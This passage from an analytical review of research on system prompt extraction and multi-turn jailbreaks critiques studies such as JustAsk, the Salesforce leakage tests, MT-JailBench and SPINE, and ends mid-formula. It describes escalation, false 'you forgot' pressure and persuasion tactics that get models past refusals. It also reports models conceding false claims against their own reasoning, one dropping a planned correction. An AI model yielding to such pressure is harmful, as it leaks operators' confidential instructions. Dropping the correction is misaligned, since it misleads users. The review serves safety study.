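The averages are misleading because few models were near them. Only four of the 12 closed models were among the eight: GPT-5.2-codex, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large. If the other closed models took one turn each, these four must have averaged about 12 to bring the overall average to 4.8. The other four of the eight were Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek V3.2, ByteDance's UI-TARS and a fine-tune of DeepSeek V3.1. Zheng and colleagues describe the most resistant group as mostly GPT models, but it includes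 only one in their full results.

The count of eight is approximate. A shorter table in the same paper lists multi-turn techniques for OpenAI's o1 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, but the full results list both as needing one question. In the log for Phi-4, a single question succeeded on the second attempt.

Despite these uncertainties, a direct request or a simple question is often enough, and escalation matters mainly for the more heavily guarded models. Older results fit this pattern. In 2023, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito sent only single messages and reset the conversation after each one. They approximately extracted 86 percent of the prompts they gave to GPT-4, averaged over three collections. None of those prompts told the model to keep them secret.

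The difficulty of extraction also depends on the prompt and the product. On GPT-4o, Li and colleagues found that a simple attack recovered less as prompts became longer and more structured. They also tested six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a computer, where an attacker sees the agent's actions but not its full reply. Direct requests recovered none of the key terms from any of the six, while the step-by-step method recovered between 4 and 77 percent. A model that reveals its prompt after one question in a plain chat may therefore require a much longer attack inside a product with a long prompt and restricted output.

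The survey also describes the models only as they were when tested. Providers can revise a model's instructions at any time, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, and developers have released newer models since January 2026.

### What the 100 percent success rate counts

The claim that all 41 extractions succeeded depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.70. At 0.75 the success rate falls to 90.2 percent, at 0.80 to 73.2 percent and at 0.85 to 46.3 percent, or 19 models. The lowest score in the survey was 0.715, and Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off after examining how the scores were distributed. Averaging the two similarity scores also raised the success rate, since six of the 41 models would fail if each score had to reach 0.70 separately.

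The origin of some scores is unclear. The log for MiniMax M2.1 contains one request, followed by a statement that no further validation was needed, although a comparison requires at least two replies. According to a note to the full results table, two models have same-technique scores and 32 have cross-technique scores, but the table lists both scores for all 41.

The recovered texts also varied widely in quality. The shares in the previous section correspond to one verbatim extraction (from Grok), 12 detailed accounts with specific rules and 28 generic descriptions. If success required recovering a specific rule, the rate would be 13 out of 41, or about 32 percent.

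All 11 models that named the wrong developer passed the agreement test. Six of them never gave the right name under any technique. Step3, made by StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on how the agent asked, and still scored 0.770. A system prompt that stated the model's name and developer would probably have prevented these mistakes, so the answers more likely came from training data than from a system prompt.

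The survey used the word "extraction" loosely in two of the hardest cases. An 11-turn conversation with GPT-5.2-codex ended in a template that the agent had requested as a fictional example, and Zheng and colleagues took this template to mirror the real prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 denied having a verbatim document and questioned how reliable its own introspection was, but the survey counted its case as a success with a score of 0.874.

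### Whether there was a prompt to extract

Claude's denial may have been accurate. Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. A program that calls a model through an API, the interface for developers, can send its own system prompt or none, so the instructions that a company writes for its consumer chatbot may not have been present.

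Some providers may add their own text to API requests. Grok returned a block of policy text with its formatting tags intact, which is hard to explain unless it was copying hidden text. The generic descriptions are weaker evidence of a system prompt, because a model trained to follow certain guidelines could describe them in much the same way without one. Running the agent on models known to have no system prompt would show how many pass anyway, but Zheng and colleagues do not report such a control.

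For most of the 41 models, then, the survey shows only that the model will talk about its guidelines, not that it disclosed a secret. This also weakens the comparison of how many turns each model needed, since a model that needed only one may have had no secret to disclose.

### Checks against known prompts

Zheng and colleagues' results are more convincing for the few systems whose true prompts they had. xAI had published Grok's system prompt, and the text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to it. For one of the specialised agents inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the extracted prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to one recovered from the software package. Both prompts banned creating, changing or deleting files, a rule too specific to be a lucky guess.

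Two more programming assistants have prompts in their public source code. With 15 attempts on each, JustAsk scored 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI. The method can therefore recover real instructions, but results vary by product. The paper reports similar scores for three closed products, including Cursor and Perplexity, but does not give the source of their true prompts.

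The paper also compares the extracted prompts with the structure that earlier research described for system prompts. According to the text, 91 percent of the extractions contained an explicit order of priorities, but the table of full results marks this feature for only 12 of the 41 models.

Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the true prompt over the course of multi-turn extractions, which is the strongest support for using agreement in place of accuracy. They don't give a sample size. If the data came from successive turns of the same conversations, the points were not independent, and the correlation is less certain than it looks.

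For their test of defensive instructions, Zheng and colleagues built the "known" prompts partly from what the models had said about themselves in the survey. A model could therefore match such a prompt by repeating its usual self-description, without using the hidden text. The paper doesn't specify whether the 0.94 correlation relies on these prompts. If it does, that figure overstates how well agreement would identify a real leak.

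### Plain requests against the full method

Zheng and colleagues also used a known prompt, 1,168 tokens long, to compare JustAsk with Raccoon, a simpler attack that uses a fixed catalogue of handwritten extraction messages. Each method had three attempts per model. Raccoon scored 0.950 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.941 on Gemini Flash, against JustAsk's 0.752 and 0.812. The two were level on Claude Sonnet 4, and JustAsk led on GPT-4o by 0.727 to 0.701. Adapting to the target seems to have helped only slightly, and only on GPT-4o, where both methods scored lowest.

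The researchers then tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with parts of it removed. Each score is the highest similarity between an extracted prompt and the true prompt within the given number of attempts.

| Method | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Questions about the model's own guidelines only | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Techniques chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
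| Full method | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The plain request scored highest at three attempts. Repeating it didn't help, and the full method overtook it at five attempts and reached 0.889 at ten. Choosing techniques at random scored nearly as high by the tenth attempt, so most of the late gain seems to come from trying different techniques and little from choosing them well. The paper gives no repeated runs for this comparison, so the 0.02 gap between random choice and the full method could be chance.

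A separate test on six other models used three runs each. The full method did better than an unguided version of the same agent on five of them and worse on Mistral Large. The average gain across all six was 10.6 percent.

Taking the best score also favours any method that produces varied replies. The researchers could pick out the closest reply because they had the true prompt, but an attacker with ten different replies would have to guess which one was right. An attempt in these tests could be a single message or a whole conversation, so the rise from three attempts to ten does not show that a longer conversation extracts more than a fresh start.

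## What a further turn adds: pressure, repetition or another attempt

A second message in the same conversation can help an attacker in several ways. Replies are partly random, so any new request gives the model another chance to disclose the system prompt. The message may also repeat a request that is still in the context, or press the model by claiming that its last answer was inadequate. A higher success rate after more turns could come from any of these. The cause matters to developers because an attacker who benefits only from extra tries could make them in fresh conversations instead. A monitor that looks for pressure within one conversation would miss those attempts.

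### The Salesforce experiment

In March 2024, Agarwal and colleagues at Salesforce measured how much a second message adds. They tested ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 2. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the results are a poor guide to current products.

Each model acted as an assistant that answered questions from documents. Its prompt contained instructions on tone, format and accuracy, along with two short documents on the subject of the question. The prompt had no instruction to keep any of this secret. GPT-4 wrote 200 questions in each of four fields: news, finance, law and medicine.

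At turn 1, the user asked one of these questions and added a second task that would make the model disclose the instructions and documents. At turn 2, the user claimed the model had forgotten to supply them and asked again. The researchers counted a leak when Rouge-L recall reached 90 percent for either the instructions or the documents.

On average, 17.7 percent of first replies and 86.2 percent of second replies leaked. GPT-4 changed the most, from 1.6 to 99.9 percent. (The paper's results for the ten models actually average 18.6 and 87.6 percent, about a point above the averages it prints.)

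The second figure counts leaks at turn 2 alone, because the researchers scored each turn separately. They sent the second message in every conversation, including those that had already leaked. Even if every conversation that leaked at turn 1 leaked again at turn 2, more than four in five of the rest must have leaked at turn 2 as well.

The true increase was probably steeper than reported. Agarwal and colleagues checked their scoring by hand on 200 replies and found that it caught every real leak. But only 64 percent of the first-turn replies it flagged were real leaks, compared with 96 percent at the second turn. Scoring that catches every leak but also raises false alarms overestimates leakage, rather than underestimating it as Agarwal and colleagues conclude, so the first-turn rate is likely too high.

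Gemini was the main exception. Its leakage rose from 29 to 96.5 percent on news questions and from 31 to 53 percent on finance, but fell from 26 to 20.5 percent on law and from 29 to 3 percent on medicine. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that filters in Google's service blocked many of the medical attempts, and one of their sample outputs is an error message from the service. If they are right, the fall to 3 percent is weak evidence of how the model itself responds to pressure.

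A disclosed document also counted as a success, although the assistant's job was to answer from those documents. Counting only replies that leaked the instructions, with or without documents, the rate across all ten models rose from 8.9 percent at turn 1 to 78.8 percent at turn 2. It rose from 10.4 to 79.3 percent for the seven closed models and from 5.6 to 77.5 percent for the three open ones. GPT-4's rate rose from 0.5 to 87.9 percent. At turn 1, 225 of GPT-3.5's 227 leaks contained only documents. The second message therefore greatly increased leaks of the instructions too, and the proportional increase was larger than in the headline figures.

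### Taking the attack apart

This attack asked for the hidden text in its first turn, so the experiment tests pressure applied after an initial attempt. The bookshop conversation is a different case because it began with an innocent question about returns.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the attack, with 200 conversations per model for each. Two of these versions began with only an ordinary question.

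| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Leaks at turn 2, all ten models | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Claim that the model forgot | 21% | 0.5% | 55.5% |
| Question only | Claim and request | 57.5% | 46% | 21.5% |
| Question and secondary task | Request repeated, no claim | 47.2% | 22.5% | 78% |
| Question and secondary task | Claim and request | 86.5% | 100% | 71% |

After an earlier attempt, adding the claim to the repeated request raised leakage by 39 points. When the second message contained both the claim and the request, leakage was 29 points higher if there had been an earlier attempt. The parts worked much better together on GPT-4, where the full attack caused a leak every time and no reduced version reached 50 percent.

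Two models did not follow the average pattern, so this kind of pressure evidently did not work on every model. Claude 2.1 leaked more after plain repetition than after the full attack, and so did Gemini (53 percent versus 43 percent). Claude 2.1 also leaked more when the user only complained than when the user complained and asked, though the complaint named the missing material and so worked as an indirect request.

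No version had an ordinary question at turn 1 and a plain request, without the claim, at turn 2. That version would have come closest to an escalating conversation, and without it nobody can tell how much of the 57.5 percent came from the claim.

The repeated request also differed from the first in what accompanied it. At turn 1, the request followed a question about, say, a company's shares, and the models that did not leak mostly answered that question and ignored the request. At turn 2, the message contained the request and nothing else to answer. This difference may explain part of the rise in the leak rate from 17.3 percent at the first turn to 47.2 percent at the second. Sending the request alone in a fresh conversation would have settled whether it does.

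Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of the effect to sycophancy, which can make a model give way even to a user who is wrong. This fits the version with no earlier attempt, where the user falsely claimed that the model had forgotten something. It fits the full attack less well, because the complaint there was largely accurate. The user had asked for the text at turn 1 and usually hadn't received it. Developers would normally want an assistant to apologise and supply what it left out. The 29 points that an earlier attempt added may only reflect the claim becoming true.

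### Whether two turns are only two tries

The main rival explanation is that a second turn is just a second try. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the formula for success within K independent attempts, each with the same chance p:

P(success within K) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A technique that works 1 percent of the time reaches about 60 percent with 90 attempts, without getting any better.

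In the version with plain repetition, 17.3 percent of first requests succeeded. Two independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once in

1 − (1 − 0.173)² = 31.6 percent

of conversations. But the repeated request leaked in 47.2 percent of conversations at the second turn alone, where an independent try would again have had a 17.3 percent chance. Under the same assumptions, an attacker would need four fresh tries to do better than 47.2 percent and eleven to do better than the full attack's 86.5 percent. On GPT-4, with a first-turn rate of 1.6 percent, reaching 99.9 percent would take more than 400.

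The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but first-turn rates in this test ran from 1.5 percent on GPT-4 to 27 percent on GPT-3.5. Unequal chances make retrying less effective, because a case that is hard on the first try is usually still hard on the second. The 31.6 percent figure therefore overstates what retrying alone would achieve, which makes the gap more convincing. The calculation also assumes that the second try is the same request under the same conditions, so the missing question matters. The arithmetic rules out simple repeats of the first message as the explanation, and such repeats also added nothing to the plain request in Zheng and colleagues' test on Claude Sonnet 4. The arithmetic does not show whether pressure, repetition or an undivided request caused the gap.

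Attempts within one conversation are not independent, because the first reply is part of the input to the second. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested how a refusal affects the next request on nine commercial models. Every conversation ended with a request for a negative opinion about some class of institutions. In one condition, the model had first refused an extreme request on an unrelated topic. That refusal lowered compliance by 12 to 31 points on five of the models and raised it on two, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, by 17 and 11 points. After a refusal, staying in the same conversation may therefore help or hurt a user's next attempt, depending on the model.

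This makes it hard to say whether the Salesforce result would carry over to current models. The older models mostly ignored the first request without mentioning it, so the user could then say the model had forgotten it. If a model explicitly declines at turn 1, that claim would contradict the model's last reply.

### How retries and judges change jailbreak results

Most of the other evidence on extra turns comes from attempts to elicit harmful content. These results are only indirect evidence about system prompt extraction, because a model may treat a request for its system prompt differently from a request for weapon instructions.

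*AutoAdv* (2025), an automated jailbreak, reports success rates of 35 percent in one turn and 86 percent within five. The paper attributes the increase to adapting to the model's replies and says that long interactions appear to weaken its defences. But five independent tries, each with a 35 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time, so retries alone could produce a result of this size. That figure would be lower if some requests were much harder than others, so retries may not explain the result. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and a fair one would have given the single-turn attack five tries.

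Two further papers make the same point about jailbreak research in general. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calculates that a request with a 1 percent chance of success has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so repeated sampling can raise the reported success rate of any jailbreak. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes the reverse, where a rate can drop sharply if an attack must succeed repeatedly to count, because the stricter test excludes attacks that succeeded once by chance. Which count is right depends on the purpose. A developer with a secret in the prompt needs to count even a single lucky success, because it leaks the secret, but anyone testing whether conversation adds something has to correct for luck.

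MT-JailBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, does this for five multi-turn jailbreaks on 159 harmful tasks. The researchers first ran each attack as designed, with up to 50 exchanges. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Finally, they counted an attack as successful only if three different language models all judged it successful. These are the results on GPT-4o.

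| Attack | Own settings and judge | Limited exchanges, own judge | Limited exchanges, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker's success fell by more than half when it could no longer restart, which suggests that it relied heavily on restarts. The limit on exchanges hardly reduced Foot-In-The-Door's success, but the stricter judging removed most of it. The ranking also depends on the target model. On GPT-5, X-Teaming came first under the final conditions with 25.2 percent, ahead of Crescendo with 18.3 percent.

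Crescendo's stability under the limit indicates that some of its success comes from how it builds a conversation. Zhang and colleagues found further support for this by replacing parts of Crescendo one at a time, as success fell most when they replaced the part that writes the messages. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, write each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance. The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because the attacks also write different kinds of messages.

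Luck still played a part, and repeating one good strategy worked about as well as trying new ones. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave Crescendo's message writer X-Teaming's retry rules and ran it repeatedly with the same general strategy and some randomness in the wording. Success rose quickly over the first few runs. X-Teaming's writer, which followed a different prepared strategy in each run, improved more slowly but ended at about the same level.

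*M2S* (2025) offers the strongest evidence that turns may not matter in themselves. It condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages, which worked as well as the original conversations or better. The single messages contain no intermediate replies, so the accumulated content of the user's messages seems to have been enough for these attacks. An attacker may still need the conversation, though, because the single messages came from conversations that someone had already worked out. The need for earlier turns is clearer in extraction. The bookshop user could not have asked about a row in the table before the assistant had written the table.

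*MultiBreak* (2026), by contrast, finds that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns rises. It compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks with one attempt each, which removes most of the advantage of retries. Messages that look harmless separately became effective jailbreaks in sequence. However, a different program wrote the single-turn attacks, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the quality of the messages.

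Many jailbreaks that allow several turns don't need them. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the median success came at turn 1 on all four models they attacked, though they had trained their attacker to succeed early.

### Sycophancy under longer pressure

The Salesforce attack applied pressure once. The idea came from an earlier test, FlipFlop, in which researchers questioned a model's answer once to see whether the model would abandon it. The sycophancy benchmarks of 2025 applied pressure over more turns, but only in short or scripted exchanges. SYCON-Bench, for example, used five turns.

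*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. A language model played a mistaken user who was sure of being right, was never persuaded, and answered each reply with a new one-sentence challenge. In 100 conversations the user believed a false fact, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and in another 100 the user believed a stereotype about a group of people. *SPINE* counted a collapse only when the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, so partial concessions didn't count.

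| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the figures for false facts include two to eight conversations in which the first answer already lacked the correct fact. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which makes its own row less reliable. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

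Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, and a persistent user does get more collapses. But their figures are running totals, which would rise with the number of turns even if every challenge were an independent try with no lasting effect. The share of surviving conversations, those with no collapse so far, that collapse in each stretch is a better test of whether pressure accumulates. On false facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed in 51 percent of conversations in the first five turns and in 86 percent of the surviving ones in turns 6 to 10, which suggests that pressure did build up. The rate hardly changed for DeepSeek V4 Pro (50 and 52 percent) and GPT-5.6 Terra (25 and 27 percent), and it fell for Claude Sonnet 5 (from 42 to 34 percent). After turn 10 it was lower for all four models, but this doesn't show that pressure had stopped working, because the survivors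 would increasingly be the cases where the model was most secure.

Other results in the same study are also hard to explain by retries. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on false facts within five turns in 20 percent of conversations that used the fixed scripts from SYCON-Bench. The rate was 33 percent when the user could adapt to the replies but had only the same four strategies, and 50 percent when an adaptive user had the full range of 24 tactics. The number of turns was the same each time, so the difference must come from what the user wrote.

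Randomness in the model's replies seems to have mattered little. Tang and colleagues tried four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Between 91 and 93 percent of the DeepSeek conversations collapsed within 25 turns at every setting, and the results at five turns were also similar across settings. If collapses were mostly due to chance, more randomness would probably have changed the rate.

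Models often conceded while their reasoning still contained the correct answer. Among the four of seven models in the study that produced readable reasoning before replying, this happened in 50 to 89 percent of the analysed collapses, depending on the model and the type of question. In one case, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note.

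An attacker might similarly hope that a model will disclose its system prompt while its reasoning still includes the instruction to keep it secret. SPINE doesn't test this, because its users pressed models to agree with false statements and never asked for hidden information. The models also held out better against stereotypes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to training that penalises endorsing them. By the same logic, a model trained to protect system prompts may resist pressure to disclose them better than it resists pressure on ordinary facts.

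### A small agreement before a larger one

The foot-in-the-door effect, to which Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo, begins with a small agreement, whereas sycophancy begins with a disagreement. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which people received a small request and, three days later, a larger one to let researchers visit their homes.

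The experimenters proposed three reasons. After agreeing once, people may feel committed, be more interested in the subject, or no longer be able to refuse by saying they never do this kind of thing. The third reason applies most clearly to a chatbot. Once the bookshop's assistant has explained one exception to the returns policy, it would contradict the conversation in its context if it said that it never discusses exceptions.

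Meincke and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion on language models in 126,000 conversations. According to Jordan's account of the study, a technique based on prior commitment had the strongest effect. On GPT-5 mini, it raised the share of objectionable requests the model did not refuse from 32.7 to 65.8 percent. The smaller act of compliance that came first was scripted, so the user was not making repeated attempts at the larger request. This makes the result better evidence that conversation history matters than any comparison in which more turns also mean more attempts.

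In one of Jordan's conditions, the user first asked a neutral factual question about the institutions concerned, which the model answered, and then asked for the negative opinion. All nine models complied less often than they did with no opening, by 17.8 points on average. Claude Opus 5's compliance fell from 29.3 to 10.8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.7 to 0.7 percent. A harmless opening had the opposite effect on LLaMA-2, which became far more willing to use a swear word after a general question about swearing.

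Both results would make sense if an opening helps only when it leads towards the final request. The question about swearing introduced the forbidden subject, while Jordan's factual questions did nothing to prompt an opinion. But this explanation is a guess based on one conversation with an old model and one set of 60 similar requests, and neither involved a system prompt. Jordan's result does at least contradict the idea that any friendly exchange makes a model more forthcoming.

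Jordan's main experiment tested door-in-the-face, the reverse of the foot-in-the-door effect, in which a smaller request follows a refused large one. A user might similarly ask for part of a system prompt after a model declines to reveal all of it. Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8 percent of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3 percent when the user asked for it directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7 percent with a direct request to 1.7 percent after a refusal. The gains appeared only when the user wanted an opinion. When the user wanted something usable, such as instructions or code, no model's rate rose significantly, and Opus 5's was 13 points lower than with a direct request.

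The type of request had a much larger effect than the earlier turns. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that models had sometimes refused and rewrote each as a request to explain the same topic. With no earlier turns, the models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. The requests were all benign or controversial, not clearly harmful, and none concerned hidden instructions. If the same pattern holds for system prompts, asking an assistant to explain its decisions may succeed in a single message where asking for the text fails. The earlier turns in an escalating conversation would then matter mainly because they reveal which decisions to ask about.

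## What earlier turns change inside the model

Earlier turns might weaken whatever produces a refusal, make disclosure the natural continuation of the text, or only teach the user what to ask. Researchers can't tell which from success rates alone. With open-weight models, they can also look for the answer in the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. So far they have mostly done this for harmful requests, or for attempts to extract a system prompt in a single message.

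### Directions and probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation, or hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers, so an activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A token's activation also depends on the tokens before it, so the activation at the end of a message reflects the earlier conversation too.

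To find a direction in this space that tracks harmfulness, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations h of each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

The score v · h then measures how far a new message lies along that direction. Researchers can find a direction for refusal in the same way, by contrasting refusals with compliant replies.

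A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ turns the result into a probability. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses one to test whether activations reveal that a model's input contains injected instructions. The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

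A probe can succeed by detecting a side effect that has no influence on the reply, so showing influence requires an intervention, such as adding or removing a direction while the model runs. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) summarises two studies that intervened in this way. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction suppressed refusal across a wide range of harmful requests. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated refusal from harmfulness. At the last token of an instruction, activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the marker that ends the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the distinction by steering the activations, so a model can comply with a request that its activations represent as harmful.

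### Crescendo and the harmless region

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examines five successful Crescendo conversations, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it hardened with circuit breakers. The researchers trained probes on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges. The probes classified held-out tokens with at least 99.7 percent accuracy, but tokens from the same reply could appear in both the training and test sets, which would inflate that figure.

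The researchers then kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. As they included more turns, the probes generally classed fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop when they added the second-to-last exchange. The share rose again when they replaced the history with a direct request for the same content. Since the reply was the same each time, the context must have caused the difference.

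The proposed explanation is that no message in the conversation is openly harmful, so the model's activations stay in a region typical of harmless text and don't trigger a refusal.

The researchers ran two further tests to see which parts of the history matter. In the first, they merged the whole conversation into one user message, without the markers showing which parts the model wrote. This made almost no difference to the probe results, and the attack generally still worked, which counts against Russinovich and colleagues' suggestion that models give special weight to text they generated themselves. In the second, they stopped the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies. The share of tokens classed as harmful rose in some conversations and hardly changed in others, where the user's messages probably had most of the effect.

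These experiments changed the context and mainly measured probe readings. The researchers did not push the activations back towards the harmful region to see whether the model would then refuse. They also had no failed attacks for comparison, and they acknowledge that the probes may have responded to some other difference between conversations and single-turn examples.

### Harmfulness across turns

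In a broader study, Husieva and Alvarez attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, which approaches its goal through a network of fictional characters. They built their directions from 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic so that subtraction would cancel the topic. Each method made 20 attempts per goal, with up to ten turns per attempt. The test set had 50 harmless goals and 50 harmful ones chosen to differ from those used in training.

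They took activations from the user's messages, in eight layers, and gave the model four versions of each conversation:

- the full history
- the current message alone
- the bare goal after harmless filler turns
- the whole conversation merged into one message

Harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart in early turns and much easier in later ones, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. They were easiest to tell apart in the middle and late layers, and generally became harder to distinguish when the researchers removed the history or merged it into one message. A direction derived from one attack worked less well on the others, particularly when X-Teaming was involved.

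Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's internal signal of harmfulness. The Crescendo study's finding that the final reply looked more harmless as the history grew does not necessarily contradict this, because the two studies took activations from different tokens and used different measures. Husieva and Alvarez used AUROC, which depends only on how examples rank, while the Crescendo study counted tokens on the harmful side of a fixed boundary.

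Some invented scores show how both results can hold. Suppose that two harmful conversations score 0.9 and 0.5 early on, two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, and a detector flags anything above 0.7. The AUROC is 0.75, and the detector catches one harmful conversation. If the harmful pair later scores 0.4 and 0.3 and the harmless pair 0.2 and 0.1, the AUROC rises to 1, but the detector catches nothing. A detector calibrated on single messages could fail in this way even as harmful and harmless conversations become easier to separate.

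The signal may be clearer in later turns simply because later messages are more explicit about the harmful goal, as Husieva and Alvarez point out. The best-performing direction also came from the final turns of conversations, so it would be expected to fit late turns best.

Their evidence about refusal is weaker. They approximated a refusal direction by contrasting successful attacks with failed ones at the end-of-turn marker. This direction separated cases less reliably than the harmfulness direction and had little similarity to it, which they take as a sign that the two are partly distinct. However, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a direction that was mostly noise would also have looked distinct.

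The study did not intervene on the model's activations, and it describes its analysis as correlational. The results are consistent with the idea that earlier turns leave the harmfulness signal intact and weaken its connection to refusal, but they don't establish it.

### Long contexts and long reasoning

An escalating conversation also lengthens the context, which might weaken refusal regardless of what the turns contain. Husieva and Alvarez cite work by Anil, Kim and their colleagues as evidence that a model's safety behaviour depends on the length and structure of the context, as well as on the final request.

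One possible reason is attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens available to it. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 20-token secrecy instruction would receive 10 percent of the weight in a 200-token context and 1 percent in a 2,000-token context. Real heads are very selective, so this arithmetic is only a reason to test whether longer conversations dilute attention to the instruction.

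*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) tests an attack on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The attack makes the model reason at length about a harmless puzzle, so that the harmful request takes up only a small part of the context. According to the paper, tokens expressing harmful intent strengthen the refusal signal and harmless tokens weaken it, an effect the researchers call refusal dilution. They tracked the signal and the model's attention as the reasoning grew longer, then intervened on the attention heads involved to test whether they affected refusal.

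*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that with reasoning switched off, certain attention heads focused on the empty space where the reasoning would have gone, and interfering with them confirmed that they support refusal. But refusal in reasoning models may not depend on a single signal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing the refusal direction from four such models made all four comply with more harmful requests. The effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 percent.

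Longer reasoning can also make a model more careful. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), a study of users' private data, longer reasoning made final answers more cautious but put more of the private data into the reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter as well as its length. If system prompts behave like private data, a product that displays the model's reasoning could reveal the system prompt there, even if the model refuses to share it in the final answer.

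### How a model copies its prompt

To repeat a system prompt word for word, a model has to carry each token from the prompt into the reply. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, looked for the attention heads that do this. A model with 6.9 billion parameters has about a thousand heads, too many to inspect by eye, so they gave each head a score:

α = (A₁ × A₂ × … × A_N)^(1/N)

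Here N is the number of tokens in the prompt, and A_t is how strongly the head links token t of the prompt to its copy in the reply. Because the A_t values are multiplied, a head scores well only if it links tokens consistently across the prompt.

Liang and colleagues compared three exact extractions with three complete failures. In the successful cases, 8 to 10 attention heads had unusually high scores, and they were largely the same heads for different prompts. Each head's attention forms a diagonal line when plotted on a grid, because it moves through the prompt one token at a time. They suggest that models learn this ability in their initial training and that certain requests activate it.

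Six cases are very few, and the comparison can't explain why copying began. The failed replies contained no copy of the prompt, so a copying head had nothing to link. The researchers suggest that removing these heads might prevent copying, but did not test this.

Their work on familiar text shows why correlations need to be tested by intervention. When they had prompts reworded to be less predictable, the rate of complete extraction from Llama-2 rose from 37 to 59 percent, even though unfamiliar wording had seemed likely to protect a prompt because more predictable prompts leaked more often. They suspect that the new wording was familiar to the model because language models had written it.

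Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RepeatLeakage*, intervened on the processing behind repetition by corrupting nouns in the input, restoring parts of the intermediate layers from a normal run, and measuring how accuracy changed. This method can locate the layers that repetition depends on, but it doesn't explain why a model told to keep its prompt secret would start repeating it.

Yang and colleagues come closer to that question. They combined 10 system prompts, 200 extraction messages and 100 secrecy instructions, which gave 200,000 cases for each of three small open models. For each case they computed

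DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

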